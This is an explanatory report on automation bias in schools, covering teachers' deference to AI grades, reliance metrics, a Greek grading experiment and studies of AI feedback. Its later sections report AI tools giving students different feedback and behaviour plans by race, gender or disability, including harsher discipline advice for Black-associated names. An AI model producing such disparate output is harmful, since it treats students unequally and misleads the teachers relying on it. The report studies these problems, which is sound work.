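# Automation Bias in Schools: How Teachers and Administrators Defer to AI Recommendations

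## What is automation bias, and how can it be measured in a school?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other available evidence, including one's own judgement. Suppose that marking software suggests a grade of 80 out of 100 for an essay that deserves a 70. A teacher who shows automation bias might read the essay, think of 70 and enter 80 anyway, or might only skim the essay because the software has already suggested a grade.

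Schools now use software to propose grades, draft feedback and support plans, estimate which students are likely to drop out, and flag essays that a chatbot may have written. They usually expect a teacher or an administrator to review the output before acting on it. This arrangement is commonly called a human in the loop, and how well it protects students depends on how well that person checks the output.

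### From the cockpit to the classroom

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots work with automated monitors and advisers, and coined the term. In a flight-simulator study they published with two colleagues in 1998, pilots received a false automated alert that called for shutting down an engine, and all of them shut it down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine on such an alert and would only have reduced its power to idle.

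Shutting down a healthy engine is a commission error, which means acting on a wrong automated recommendation. A teacher who enters the unearned 80 makes the same kind of error. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A counsellor makes this error when the school's early warning system (software that estimates which students are likely to drop out or fail, so that schools can help them) does not flag a student whose attendance has collapsed, and the counsellor overlooks the student as a result. Omission errors are harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen to question.

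In a 2010 review of research on pilots and other operators, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias overlaps heavily with complacency, an older aviation term for not closely monitoring a system that usually works. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 newer studies from fields such as healthcare and psychology and treated the two terms as interchangeable. They applied the aviation researchers' two types of error to AI systems.

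Romeo and Conti also contrast automation bias with its opposite. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. They see both as signs of trust that does not match what the system can do. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is better than the alternative.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are outcomes, and neither is enough to show that a teacher tends to favor or distrust software. A teacher who replaces a program's sound grade because she misread the essay has under-relied on the software, but she may have nothing against algorithms. To show aversion, a researcher would have to give teachers the same grade, telling some that it came from a colleague and others that it came from a program. Similarly, a teacher who accepts a program's wrong grade of 80 might be a generous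 marker who would have given the essay 80 anyway, in which case the software did not cause the error. There are several competing explanations for why people defer when they do.

### Which decisions start from an automated output

*Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) describes how Common Sense Media, a group that studies young people's use of technology, tested four AI assistants made for teachers. Such assistants plan lessons, adapt coursework and help with grading. Some also suggest how to handle a disruptive student, and three of the four could draft an individualized education program (IEP), the plan of goals and services that US law requires for a student who needs special education. The group's report warned teachers about automation bias by name.

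Those assistants are only some of the AI tools schools use, because risk scores, cheating detectors and safety monitors come as separate products. The usual division of labour is roughly as follows, though schools differ in who makes the final decision.

| What the software puts forward | Who normally decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| A grade on an assignment | Classroom teacher | The mark that goes on the record |
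| Feedback, a lesson or an adapted text | Classroom teacher | What the student reads and works on |
| A draft IEP or other disability plan | Special education teacher, with the student's team and parents | Goals, services and accommodations |
| A strategy for a disruptive student | Teacher, sometimes with a counsellor | How the school responds to the behaviour |
| A dropout or failure risk score | Counsellor or administrator | Who gets extra help |
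| A flag for AI-written work | Teacher, then an administrator if discipline follows | Whether to question or penalise the student |
| An alert about possible self-harm or violence | Administrator or counsellor | Whether to call the family or the police |

A weak worksheet wastes part of a lesson, but the teacher can fix it the next day, whereas a wrong grade or accusation affects one student and may never be corrected. Jaime Moss, a science teacher quoted in Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026), similarly distinguished using AI to draft an exit ticket, the short question that closes a lesson, from using it to review student work.

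### How much schools use these tools

Most American teachers now use AI in some form. In an Education Week survey from August to October 2026, 62% of 590 teachers used it in their classrooms at least a little. The figure was 61% in 2025 and 34% in 2023, so growth seems to have stalled, although Education Week also cites a survey by the research organisation RAND in which AI use for maths teaching rose from 45% in 2025 to 74% in 2026. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reported a Gallup poll in which 59% of school educators had used AI tools in the previous year.

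Teachers use AI mostly for preparation. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) surveyed 545 teachers in April and May 2026 and found that 62% had used AI for their work. Among those users, 69% had made quizzes, study guides or other classroom materials with it and 52% had planned lessons, but only 15%, or about 9% of all teachers surveyed, had used it to grade work or write feedback. The American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a single US district, where 94% of educators used AI in some capacity, more for planning lessons and writing to parents than for grading and analysing student work.

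Other surveys found the same order but a gap of a different size. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reported a poll by TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials. The Walton Family Foundation's *Teaching for Tomorrow* asked about tasks teachers do with AI at least once a month. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee's *Hand in Hand* (2025) surveyed 806 teachers for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation. In England, Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* used data from a daily survey app for teachers.

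| Survey | Who the percentages describe | Preparing lessons or materials | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | US teachers who use AI, spring 2026 | 69% | 15% |
| THE Journal | 11,500 educators worldwide, 2026 | 44% | 4% |
| Walton Family Foundation | All US teachers, monthly or more, 2024–25 | 37% | 16% |
| Laird and colleagues | US teachers, 2024–25 | 69% | 45% |
| Wespieser | Teachers in England who have used AI, late 2025 | 54% | 46% |

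The spread from 4% to 46% is too wide to be a real difference in behaviour, and differences in the questions probably explain much of it. Laird and colleagues asked about "grading tools", which a teacher could take to include software that scores multiple-choice quizzes. Wespieser described AI marking as more limited in depth than the 46% suggests, and concluded that most use of AI is for tasks other than marking. In the two American polls with the plainest questions about grading, roughly one teacher in eleven reported any use of AI for it (Ipsos) and roughly one in six reported monthly use (Walton Family Foundation).

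Grading is also a poor stand-in for all decisions about students. Of the 275 special education teachers in the survey by Laird and colleagues, 57% had used AI to help with IEPs or with 504 plans, which set out accommodations for students with disabilities. The year before, 39% had. The share who had used it to write such a plan in full went from 8% to 15%. (The wording of the question changed slightly between the two years, so the rise is less certain than the level.)

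In the Ipsos survey, 51% of the teachers who had tried detection software relied on it at least a little to judge whether a student's work was the student's own. These teachers made up nearly three in ten of all teachers, about three times as many as had used AI to grade or write feedback.

Data on administrators are sparser and older. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, a RAND report by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, found that nearly 60% of principals used AI in the 2023–24 school year, mainly for administrative tasks such as drafting communications. HMH's *Educators Believe Technology Can Help Students Succeed* (2026) reports a newer figure of 80%, up from 10% in 2023, but HMH sells classroom materials, and its survey pooled administrators with teachers. Neither figure measures how often a principal acts on a risk score or a safety alert.

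### Measuring reliance

Usage figures cannot reveal whether anybody catches the mistakes. For that, somebody has to know which outputs were wrong, and then count what the reviewers did with them:

**Over-reliance rate** = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

**Under-reliance rate** = right outputs rejected ÷ right outputs shown

In an invented example, software grades 100 essays and gets 10 wrong. Teacher A accepts every grade, so 10 wrong grades go into the gradebook. A's over-reliance rate is 100% (10 of 10 wrong grades accepted), and the under-reliance rate is 0% (0 of 90 correct grades rejected).

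Teacher B is more sceptical and corrects 6 of the 10 wrong grades, which lowers the over-reliance rate to 40%. But B also overrides 9 of the 90 right grades, replacing each with a wrong one. (An override is a reviewer's decision to replace the system's output with a different one.) The under-reliance rate is therefore 10%. B's students end up with 4 + 9 = 13 wrong grades, more than A's students have, even though B deferred to the software less.

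The reason is that right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a small rate of needless overrides does more damage than a much larger rate of missed errors. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *o* the over-reliance rate and *u* the under-reliance rate, and if every correction of a wrong grade lands on the right one, then

share of final decisions that are wrong = *e* × *o* + (1 − *e*) × *u*

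For Teacher B this is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.13. The result depends heavily on how accurate the software is. If B's two rates stayed the same, B would leave fewer errors than A when the software got more than one grade in seven wrong. With 20 wrong grades in 100, B would leave 16 errors and A would leave 20.

A school can't easily tell whether its teachers should defer less without knowing the software's error rate on its own students. The formula also counts all errors equally, which may be tolerable for essay grades but is a bad assumption for accusations of cheating, where punishing an innocent student is much worse than letting a guilty one go.

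### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

The share of suggestions that teachers accept is easy to get from software logs, but a high share does not by itself show automation bias. In the example above, a flawless reviewer would accept 90 of the 100 grades, because 90 of them are right.

Suppose an AI assigns 100 grades and 10 are wrong. Two teachers could each accept 90 of them with very different results. One rejects exactly the 10 wrong grades and leaves no errors. The other accepts all 10 wrong grades and replaces 10 correct ones with wrong ones, leaving 20 errors. The acceptance rate is informative only alongside the AI's error rate, and even then it gives only a minimum for how many wrong grades a teacher accepted. For example, a teacher who accepts 97 of these grades must have accepted at least 7 wrong ones.

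Even Teacher A's perfect score for over-reliance doesn't prove automation bias, because A may have read every essay closely and would have made the same 10 mistakes alone. Automation bias means that the recommendation changed the decision, so testing for it requires some idea of what teachers would decide without the recommendation. A researcher can get that from a second group of teachers who grade the same essays unaided. If the group with the software makes more mistakes on those 10 essays than the unaided group does, the suggestions caused the extra mistakes. Researchers have run only a few direct experiments on educators, including one on grading in Greece.

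The other way is to ask each teacher for a grade before revealing the software's. This is sequential review: the reviewer records a judgement first, then sees the AI's recommendation and may revise. It allows a third measure, which psychologists use in research on how people take advice:

**Weight of advice** = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose the teacher from the opening example first writes down 70, then sees the software's 80 and settles on 78. The weight of advice is (78 − 70) ÷ (80 − 70) = 0.8. A value of 0 means the teacher ignored the advice, and 1 means the teacher adopted it fully. The calculation excludes cases where the first judgement equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero.

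Weight of advice has the advantage that it can be calculated without knowing the correct grade, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish good deference from bad. Moving from 70 to 78 is a mistake if the essay deserves 70 and an improvement if it deserves 80. The measure also requires a first opinion formed without the AI's help, so it cannot be calculated from ordinary marking software that displays its grade from the start. This arrangement is called concurrent review, because the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation before forming a judgement. Any opinion the teacher then records may already have been affected by anchoring, the pull of a first number or suggestion on a later judgement.

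The two reliance rates also have a weakness, because someone must establish which outputs were wrong. That is simple for an arithmetic quiz. For essays, the best available standard is often a grade that several experienced markers agree on, but such markers often disagree. Dropout scores are even harder to check, because the school's response can change the outcome. If the system flags a student, the school steps in and the student graduates, the flag will look like a false positive (a flag on a student who does not have the problem the system claims to detect), even though it may have been right.

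Measuring omission errors takes one more step. When an early warning system fails to flag a student who is about to drop out, the missing flag is also a wrong output and should be counted with the others. A school that reviews only flagged students will never find these cases. To estimate how many such students its staff miss, the school would have to sample students without a flag and look into each one as if there had been no software.

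## Do teachers correct wrong AI grades?

In the one large experiment on this question, teachers on average only partly corrected wrong grades. When a grade was too low, they corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had given the grade. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a plainly wrong grade. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI grading system had.

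### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited teachers from ordinary day schools through official email lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. Each teacher saw one exercise from their own subject, with a checklist showing which of its five parts were right or wrong and a grade of 5 out of 10.

For about half the teachers, four of the five parts were right, so the work deserved an 8 and the grade of 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one part was right, so the work deserved a 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers assigned both the version and the label (colleague or AI) at random. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

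**Grading fairness gap** = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. If a teacher sees the harsh version and raises the grade from 5 to 6, her gap is |6 − 8| = 2. The gap would be 3 if she left the grade at 5, 0 if she raised it to 8, and 1 if she overshot and gave a 9. In the lenient version, a teacher who lowers the grade from 5 to 4 has a gap of |4 − 2| = 2.

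The researchers deliberately used a checklist that made the fair grade easy to work out, so if a teacher left the grade too low, difficulty in judging the work was unlikely to be the reason. Real grading is harder because the teacher has to decide whether each part is right, perhaps at the end of a long pile of scripts. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity and fatigue could make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

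A fair grade of 8 also assumes that each part is worth two points. A teacher who thought the one wrong part was the most important might reasonably give a 7. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with the fair grade set one point higher and one point lower, and the results held.

### What teachers did with the wrong grades

The table shows the average gaps that Goulas and colleagues found. The adjusted difference accounts for each teacher's subject, county and personal characteristics, including how generously they graded an earlier exercise. The 95% confidence interval, in brackets, is roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

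| Wrong grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient (5 for work worth 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Every original grade was off by three points. Assuming no teacher overcorrected, teachers removed 54% of the error when they thought a harsh grade came from a colleague and 47% when they thought it came from an AI.

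The over-reliance rate, the share of teachers who accepted the wrong grade, can't be calculated from these averages. An average gap of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers left the 5 alone and half corrected it to 8, or that everyone moved it halfway. But because a teacher who leaves the 5 has a gap of 3, at most 53% (1.584 ÷ 3) of the teachers with a harsh AI grade can have done so, compared with at most 46% of those with a harsh grade from a colleague. The real shares may be much lower, and anyone can calculate them from the anonymised data the researchers have deposited.

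### How large is the effect of the AI label?

According to the published abstract, the AI label made the gap 22% larger in the harsh version. That figure is the adjusted difference divided by the average gap for a colleague's grade (0.300 ÷ 1.384 = 0.217). The unadjusted averages differ by 0.200, or about 14%.

The adjustment is legitimate because randomly chosen groups can still differ by chance in traits that affect grading. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from about 8% to 36% of the colleague group's gap, and both 14% and 22% are well inside it. The data support the conclusion that the AI label had some effect on harsh grades, probably a few tenths of a point out of 10.

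That is small compared with the 1.4 points by which teachers missed the fair grade even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake. Some of this larger gap is probably anchoring on the suggested 5. Some may be disagreement about what the work deserved, and some may be inattention, since the typical teacher finished the survey in about seven minutes. The experiment cannot separate these, because every teacher saw a suggested grade. The researchers could have measured the effect of the suggestion itself by having another group grade the same exercise without one.

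The experiment measures how much *more* teachers defer to an AI than to a colleague, so the full influence of an AI's grade could be much larger. A teacher who defers equally to both adds nothing to the 22%, even though she may be showing automation bias by favouring the AI's grade over the checklist in front of her.

Goulas and colleagues write that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested grade. Their evidence is a plot in which many grades cluster at the "benchmark" grade. Elsewhere in the article, though, "benchmark" means the fair grade. If it means that in the plot too, the cluster would show that many teachers corrected the error completely.

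### Did teachers catch the lenient errors?

The average gaps were larger in the lenient version than in the harsh one, whoever had supposedly given the grade. The researchers found that teachers tended to inflate grades in the lenient version, and many may dislike giving a student 2 out of 10. The article's summary states that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" under both labels, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking they handled the lenient grades well.

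The experiment did not detect a difference between the two labels in the lenient version, but this does not show that they had the same effect. The confidence interval runs from −0.627 to 0.412, so the AI label could have narrowed the gap by about a third or widened it by about a fifth. That range also includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version (0.300).

The article's main argument is that deference depends on the direction of the error. To support it, the label's effect has to differ between the harsh and lenient versions. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference from a statistical model that combines both versions. A rough check from the two published intervals, treating the groups as independent, gives weaker support. It puts the difference at 0.41, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.96, which includes zero. The combined model can be more precise than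 this check, but the argument about direction depends heavily on the combined model's result.

Researchers register a trial in advance so that readers can tell planned analyses from ones chosen after seeing the data. The registration for this experiment, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a plan to give 600 teachers initial grades from either a human or an AI and measure how close the teachers' own grades came to them. The public part of the registration doesn't mention separating harsh grades from lenient ones either, but the part closed to the public may.

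The switch to a different outcome, the distance from the fair grade, is less worrying. For any grade between 5 and 8 in the harsh version, the distance from the suggested grade and the distance from the fair grade add up to 3, so each can be calculated from the other.

### Do real AI graders err on the harsh side?

If AI graders were nearly always too generous, extra deference to harsh grades would seldom hurt anyone. Some evidence points to generosity. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent grading handwritten university exams gave 0.68 marks more on average than the human grader, despite having detailed marking criteria. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Flodén in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored work about 3 percentage points higher than teachers did. It lists human review of every grade as a safeguard against such errors, but the Greek teachers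 performed this kind of check imperfectly.

However, an average can hide errors in both directions. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a test of three leading models, using the versions current in April 2026, on more than 750 psychology essays. The models matched the human degree classification only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst essays. The researchers warned of "homogenised" grading that underestimates brilliance.

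A grader that pulls scores towards the middle would give a 5 both to work that deserves an 8 and to work that deserves a 2. The Greek experiment used these two errors. Strong students would need their teachers to restore the missing points, but in the experiment the AI label made teachers correct less when the grade was too low.

### Were younger and more tech-confident teachers worse at this?

In the harsh version, Goulas and colleagues found significant effects of the AI label in four subgroups:

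| Teachers | Extra gap with the AI label |
|---|---|
| Under 51 | 0.463 |
| With a master's degree or doctorate | 0.442 |
| In the humanities | 0.533 |
| High self-rated technological literacy | 0.486 |

The effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, taught science or mathematics, or rated their technological literacy lower. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou concludes that the people pushing for AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors.

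The data do not yet support that conclusion. An effect can easily be significant in one group and not in another when the groups barely differ, especially if both groups are small. Establishing a difference requires testing it directly. The researchers urge caution because the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age. They also compared teachers on nine characteristics, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely some are to look important by chance.

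The labels are also relative. "Younger" here means under 51, and the average respondent was about 50. The median self-rating for technological literacy was 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so many teachers in the less confident group probably still felt comfortable with technology. It is safer to conclude that confidence with technology did not visibly protect teachers from the influence of harsh AI grades.

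Respondents were about nine years older than the average Greek schoolteacher, and 8% had a doctorate, compared with roughly 2% of the profession. If the subgroup pattern is real, the age difference would cause the study to underestimate the overall effect among Greek teachers, while the education difference would cause it to overestimate the effect.

### Why defer to a grader you rate lower?

The Greek teachers were lukewarm about AI grading. On scales from −5 to 5, their average answer was almost exactly neutral on whether AI grades fairly (0.03), and mildly negative on whether they would be willing to hand grading to AI (−1.03) and whether doing so would be ethical (−1.33). Nearly half of them used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, so they did not reject the technology in general. Most of the reservations they wrote down concerned students' circumstances. One teacher asked whether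 an AI could take account of a student's absence due to illness.

Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, misdescribes the experiment. The teachers reported trusting the AI less than a colleague, and they deferred to it more than to a colleague only when its grade was harsh.

Megalokonomou drew a different lesson in an interview with PsyPost, a psychology news site: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). The averages cannot establish this, because a group can be sceptical overall while its least sceptical members do most of the deferring. Opinions in this sample varied widely, with standard deviations of around 3 points on each question.

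The article's own explanation runs through what teachers thought of the grader. After entering a grade, each teacher rated the colleague or AI on ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and on whether the reasoning behind the grade was understandable. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For the ability rating, the calculation is in essence:

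**Indirect effect** = (AI label's effect on the ability rating) × (ability rating's effect on the gap)

In the harsh version, this was +0.218, or 73% of the total effect of 0.300. Goulas and colleagues interpret it to mean that the AI label made teachers think the grader was more able, and that teachers who thought so corrected less of the error.

But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's in both versions. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If, to use invented numbers, the AI label lowers the ability rating by 1 point and each extra point of rating widens the gap by 0.1, the indirect effect is −1 × 0.1 = −0.1, so the AI label should have made teachers correct more.

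The number can be positive only if either the label raised the ability rating in the harsh version, which contradicts the reported averages, or teachers who thought the grader less able left larger gaps, which contradicts the explanation. The second possibility would fit what Megalokonomou told Dolan, but it would leave the deference unexplained. The main article gives only the product for each rating, not the two factors that would show which possibility is correct.

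The researchers also suggest that harshness may signal competence. Teachers thought the AI less able than a colleague, but the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh than when it was lenient. This might help explain why the AI label had different effects in the two versions, but not why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI than to an equally harsh colleague, whom they still thought more able.

In the lenient version, the results do fit the account. Teachers rated the AI lower on all five qualities, and those who gave lower ratings left smaller gaps, so the analysis found that lower ratings led to more correction. Distrust seems to have gone with vigilance here, but the total difference between the labels was too uncertain to confirm a benefit.

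Timing is also a problem, because teachers rated the grader after entering their own grade. Silicon Canals, an online publication, pointed out that a teacher who had just let a 5 stand had a reason to rate the grader favourably. The researchers chose this order so that the rating questions would not influence the grades, and they describe the results as suggestive. They also estimated a 47% share for perceived responsibility. Since 73% and 47% add up to more than 100%, the two shares must overlap, and neither is a separate portion of the effect.

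Evidence from outside education suggests that distrust of AI can help people check its work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI-generated labels. Those with more negative attitudes to AI corrected it more often and were more accurate overall, though they also changed more correct labels.

### Other studies of teachers reviewing AI output

Goulas and colleagues present their experiment as the first to test whether teachers can spot and correct inaccurate grades that carry an AI label. Research on how teachers respond to algorithms in general is older. Kaufmann (2021), in *Algorithm appreciation or aversion?*, compared how much working and trainee teachers accept advice from computer models, and noted that earlier studies had found teachers to be averse to algorithms. The Greek result is compatible with those studies, because a teacher can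 dislike AI grading and still fail to correct a particular grade.

In a small Singapore study, *Human or AI?*, Khan, Liow and Ang (2025) showed 33 schoolteachers ten pieces of design coursework, each with three unlabelled sets of scores, one from an AI, one from teaching assistants, and one that averaged the two. The teachers generally preferred the assistants' scores for six of the ten pieces. This gives no sign that teachers find an AI's scores especially convincing on their merits. However, they were choosing among ready-made scores, and the researchers had not planted any errors for them to correct.

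Other studies record how often teachers change what an AI produces, and the rates differ widely. In a user test of a grading tool for project reports, *CoGrader* (2025), instructors adjusted or overrode about 64% of the scores and comments the AI proposed on one set of criteria. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) found that 117 teachers left AI-written feedback unchanged about 80% of the time. The tasks differed, since only the first involved scores. People may also check more carefully when testing a new tool for researchers than they would in their normal grading.

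Like any acceptance rate, neither figure shows how well the teachers checked. Many of the changes may have been matters of taste. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), university teaching assistants added to AI feedback even when they thought it was accurate, for instance by quoting the passage a comment referred to.

*Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* suggests that medical teachers can rely too little on AI. The teachers reviewed an AI's classification of exam questions under Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by the kind of thinking they demand. The researchers compared the AI's classifications and the teachers' judgements with those of experts. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

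That figure should be read with care, because anyone who disagrees with a mostly accurate system will often be wrong. In the invented example earlier, Teacher B disagreed with the software on 15 grades and was right about 6 of them, or 40%, despite catching most of its errors. A low success rate in disagreements suggests that the teachers should have changed the AI's classification less often, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors they caught.

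### Trials that could fill the gaps

The Greek team has registered two more trials on grading, and both include teachers who grade without any AI. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) plan to have about 1,500 schoolteachers grade several short pieces of work. For each piece, a teacher will see no suggestion, an AI's suggested grade, or the same suggestion with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some suggestions will be right and others wrong.

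This design could measure most of what the first experiment could not. Comparing teachers who see a wrong suggestion with those who see none would show the suggestion's full effect on their grading, including anchoring. Including correct suggestions would let the researchers calculate under-reliance as well as over-reliance. But the registered design has no group that receives the same grade from a colleague, so it could not show how much of the effect is due to the suggestion coming from an AI.

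*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned larger trial with 3,000 teachers and real handwritten student work. A third grade without AI, a third can consult an ordinary chatbot, and a third can consult an assistant set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. The researchers also vary the student's name on the work to test whether teachers grade identical work differently depending on who they think wrote it, and whether AI reduces or increases that difference.

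The trial could test whether a harsh assistant's advice lowers grades on more realistic work. It had no lenient assistant, so it could not repeat the Greek experiment's main comparison, between harsh and lenient advice.

Neither registry entry contains results, although the planned end dates were January and July 2026. In August 2026, Monash Business School still described the research on AI and teachers' grading biases as a future project.

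## Can teachers see what is wrong with AI-written feedback, lessons and support plans?

Teachers who read closely can see some problems, such as factual and arithmetic errors, although researchers have barely measured how often teachers catch them. Other faults do not show in any single document, so even a careful reader will approve the document.

Generated text is harder to check than a grade because many different versions would be acceptable. A teacher reviewing a paragraph of feedback or a behaviour plan has no answer key or checklist like the one the Greek teachers used. She has to judge whether the text is accurate and whether it leaves out something more important.

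### Mistakes a teacher could find by reading

AI feedback contains errors even under favourable conditions. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a language model commented on a mock statistics exam taken by 70 university students. The instructors had given it the correct answers, but 167 of its 2,389 comments (7%) still contained errors. Some were trivial, such as rejecting "0.30 Euro" when the answer was 30 cents, but others were misleading explanations of statistical concepts.

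Teachers say they look for such errors. Many of the educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) used language models only for material they could review before students saw it, and one said "we always double check". Interviews cannot show how many errors this checking catches, and other research gives reason to doubt that it is reliable. *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which teachers struggled to find mistakes in AI-written maths problems, one of them with trainee teachers. In the paper's own study, seven maths teachers used ChatGPT to rewrite textbook problems around their students' interests. The paper concludes that putting a teacher in the loop makes critical checking possible but does not guarantee it.

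A similar study, *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026), recorded no case of a teacher pointing out a mathematical error in a finished problem, though teachers asked 25 times for clearer maths or different vocabulary and objected 16 times to the numbers the AI had chosen. The paper concludes that real errors were rare. But 18 student comments described the maths as unclear, and one student wrote that "the problem itself didn't make sense". The problems may have been correct but badly worded, or the teachers may have missed faults that their students then ran into.

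The most reassuring result comes from tutors rather than classroom teachers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five UK secondary schools, in which expert tutors checked every AI-drafted message before a student received it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with at most a character or two changed. Approval alone doesn't show that the messages were sound, but the students also did at least as well as those chatting with human tutors on every outcome measured, so the approved messages were probably mostly sound. However, a short hint about one maths problem is about the easiest kind of generated text to check.

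### The same essay, different feedback

A comment can be accurate but unfair if a different student would have received a better one for the same work. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested for this with 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 or 14 years old). Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that the "face" on Mars is a natural landform.

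The researchers asked four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama) to act as a middle school English teacher and write comments to help students revise their essays. They then repeated the request with the same essays and one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation." Any systematic change in the feedback therefore came from the added sentence.

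The feedback changed with nearly every description:

- **Achievement.** Supposed low achievers got brief corrections of spelling and unclear sentences. Supposed high achievers got praise and suggestions for developing their arguments.
- **Learning English.** The models concentrated on spelling, verb tense and capital letters. Without the description, they wrote more about claims and evidence.
- **Learning disability.** The comments were warm and simply worded, and often recommended shorter sentences.
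- **Race.** Feedback for Black students praised their personal experience and sometimes addressed them as future leaders. Feedback for Hispanic students dwelt on correct English and family. White students heard more about evidence and structure.
- **Gender.** One model told a supposed girl "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" Supposed boys were more likely to get requests for evidence and reasoning.

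To measure the change, Tan and colleagues found the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback for each description from the comparison feedback. They calculated what percentage of the text those words made up, leaving out common function words and words about the essay topic. The table uses their adjusted estimates. Each row is based on a different set of 20 words, so the rows are not comparable.

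| Description added | Distinctive words, no description | Distinctive words, with description |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Low achieving | 10.6% | 13.0% |

The description "Black" almost tripled the percentage, from one such word in every hundred to about three. These are ordinary words like "powerful", "experience" and "perspective", so a teacher reading one set of comments has no reason to notice them. Even the researchers needed about 300 essays per condition before their word lists stabilized.

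The researchers chose these words because they were more common in the feedback for that description, so the increases partly result from the selection. The words themselves are stronger evidence than the increases. Word counts also cannot establish that the feedback was worse. The models had instructions to address the student's needs, and a good teacher might well give more help with grammar to a student who is learning English. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting feedback is not wrong in itself, but they object that the assumptions are hidden and that corrections of surface errors displaced comments on the argument. It is much harder to think of a good reason for the feedback to change with the student's race.

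The AI gave Black students more praise and less correction than White students. The words "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were all less common in feedback for Black students, although the paper's discussion section lists them among the students whose feedback over-explained the rules of English. Earlier research cited in the paper found the same pattern of more praise and less correction in human teachers, especially White teachers commenting on the work of minority students. A reviewer with that habit is unlikely to find it odd in AI feedback.

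Few teachers would type a student's race into a prompt, and the effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers supplied only a name. But software connected to a school's records may pass such details to the model without the teacher doing anything. Sparks (2026) points out in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* that the study did not include the newest models, so the sizes of the effects may not hold for current tools. The study found a disparity, but no teachers took part, so it did not measure how likely they would be to notice it.

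### Why reading one plan at a time cannot reveal a disparity

Common Sense Media's 2025 test of four AI teacher assistants found both obvious and hidden faults. Prothero reported that MagicSchool, when asked for a picture of a "thug", produced religious images of Jesus, which any teacher who looked at them would reject.

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that testers asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for a behaviour plan for a student who struggled with reading and acted aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with white students and 50 times with names associated with Black students. For "Annie", Gemini recommended calm, non-escalating responses and consistent positive reinforcement. For "Lakeesha", it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression. "Kareem" got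 a single line about setting clear expectations and teaching replacement behaviours.
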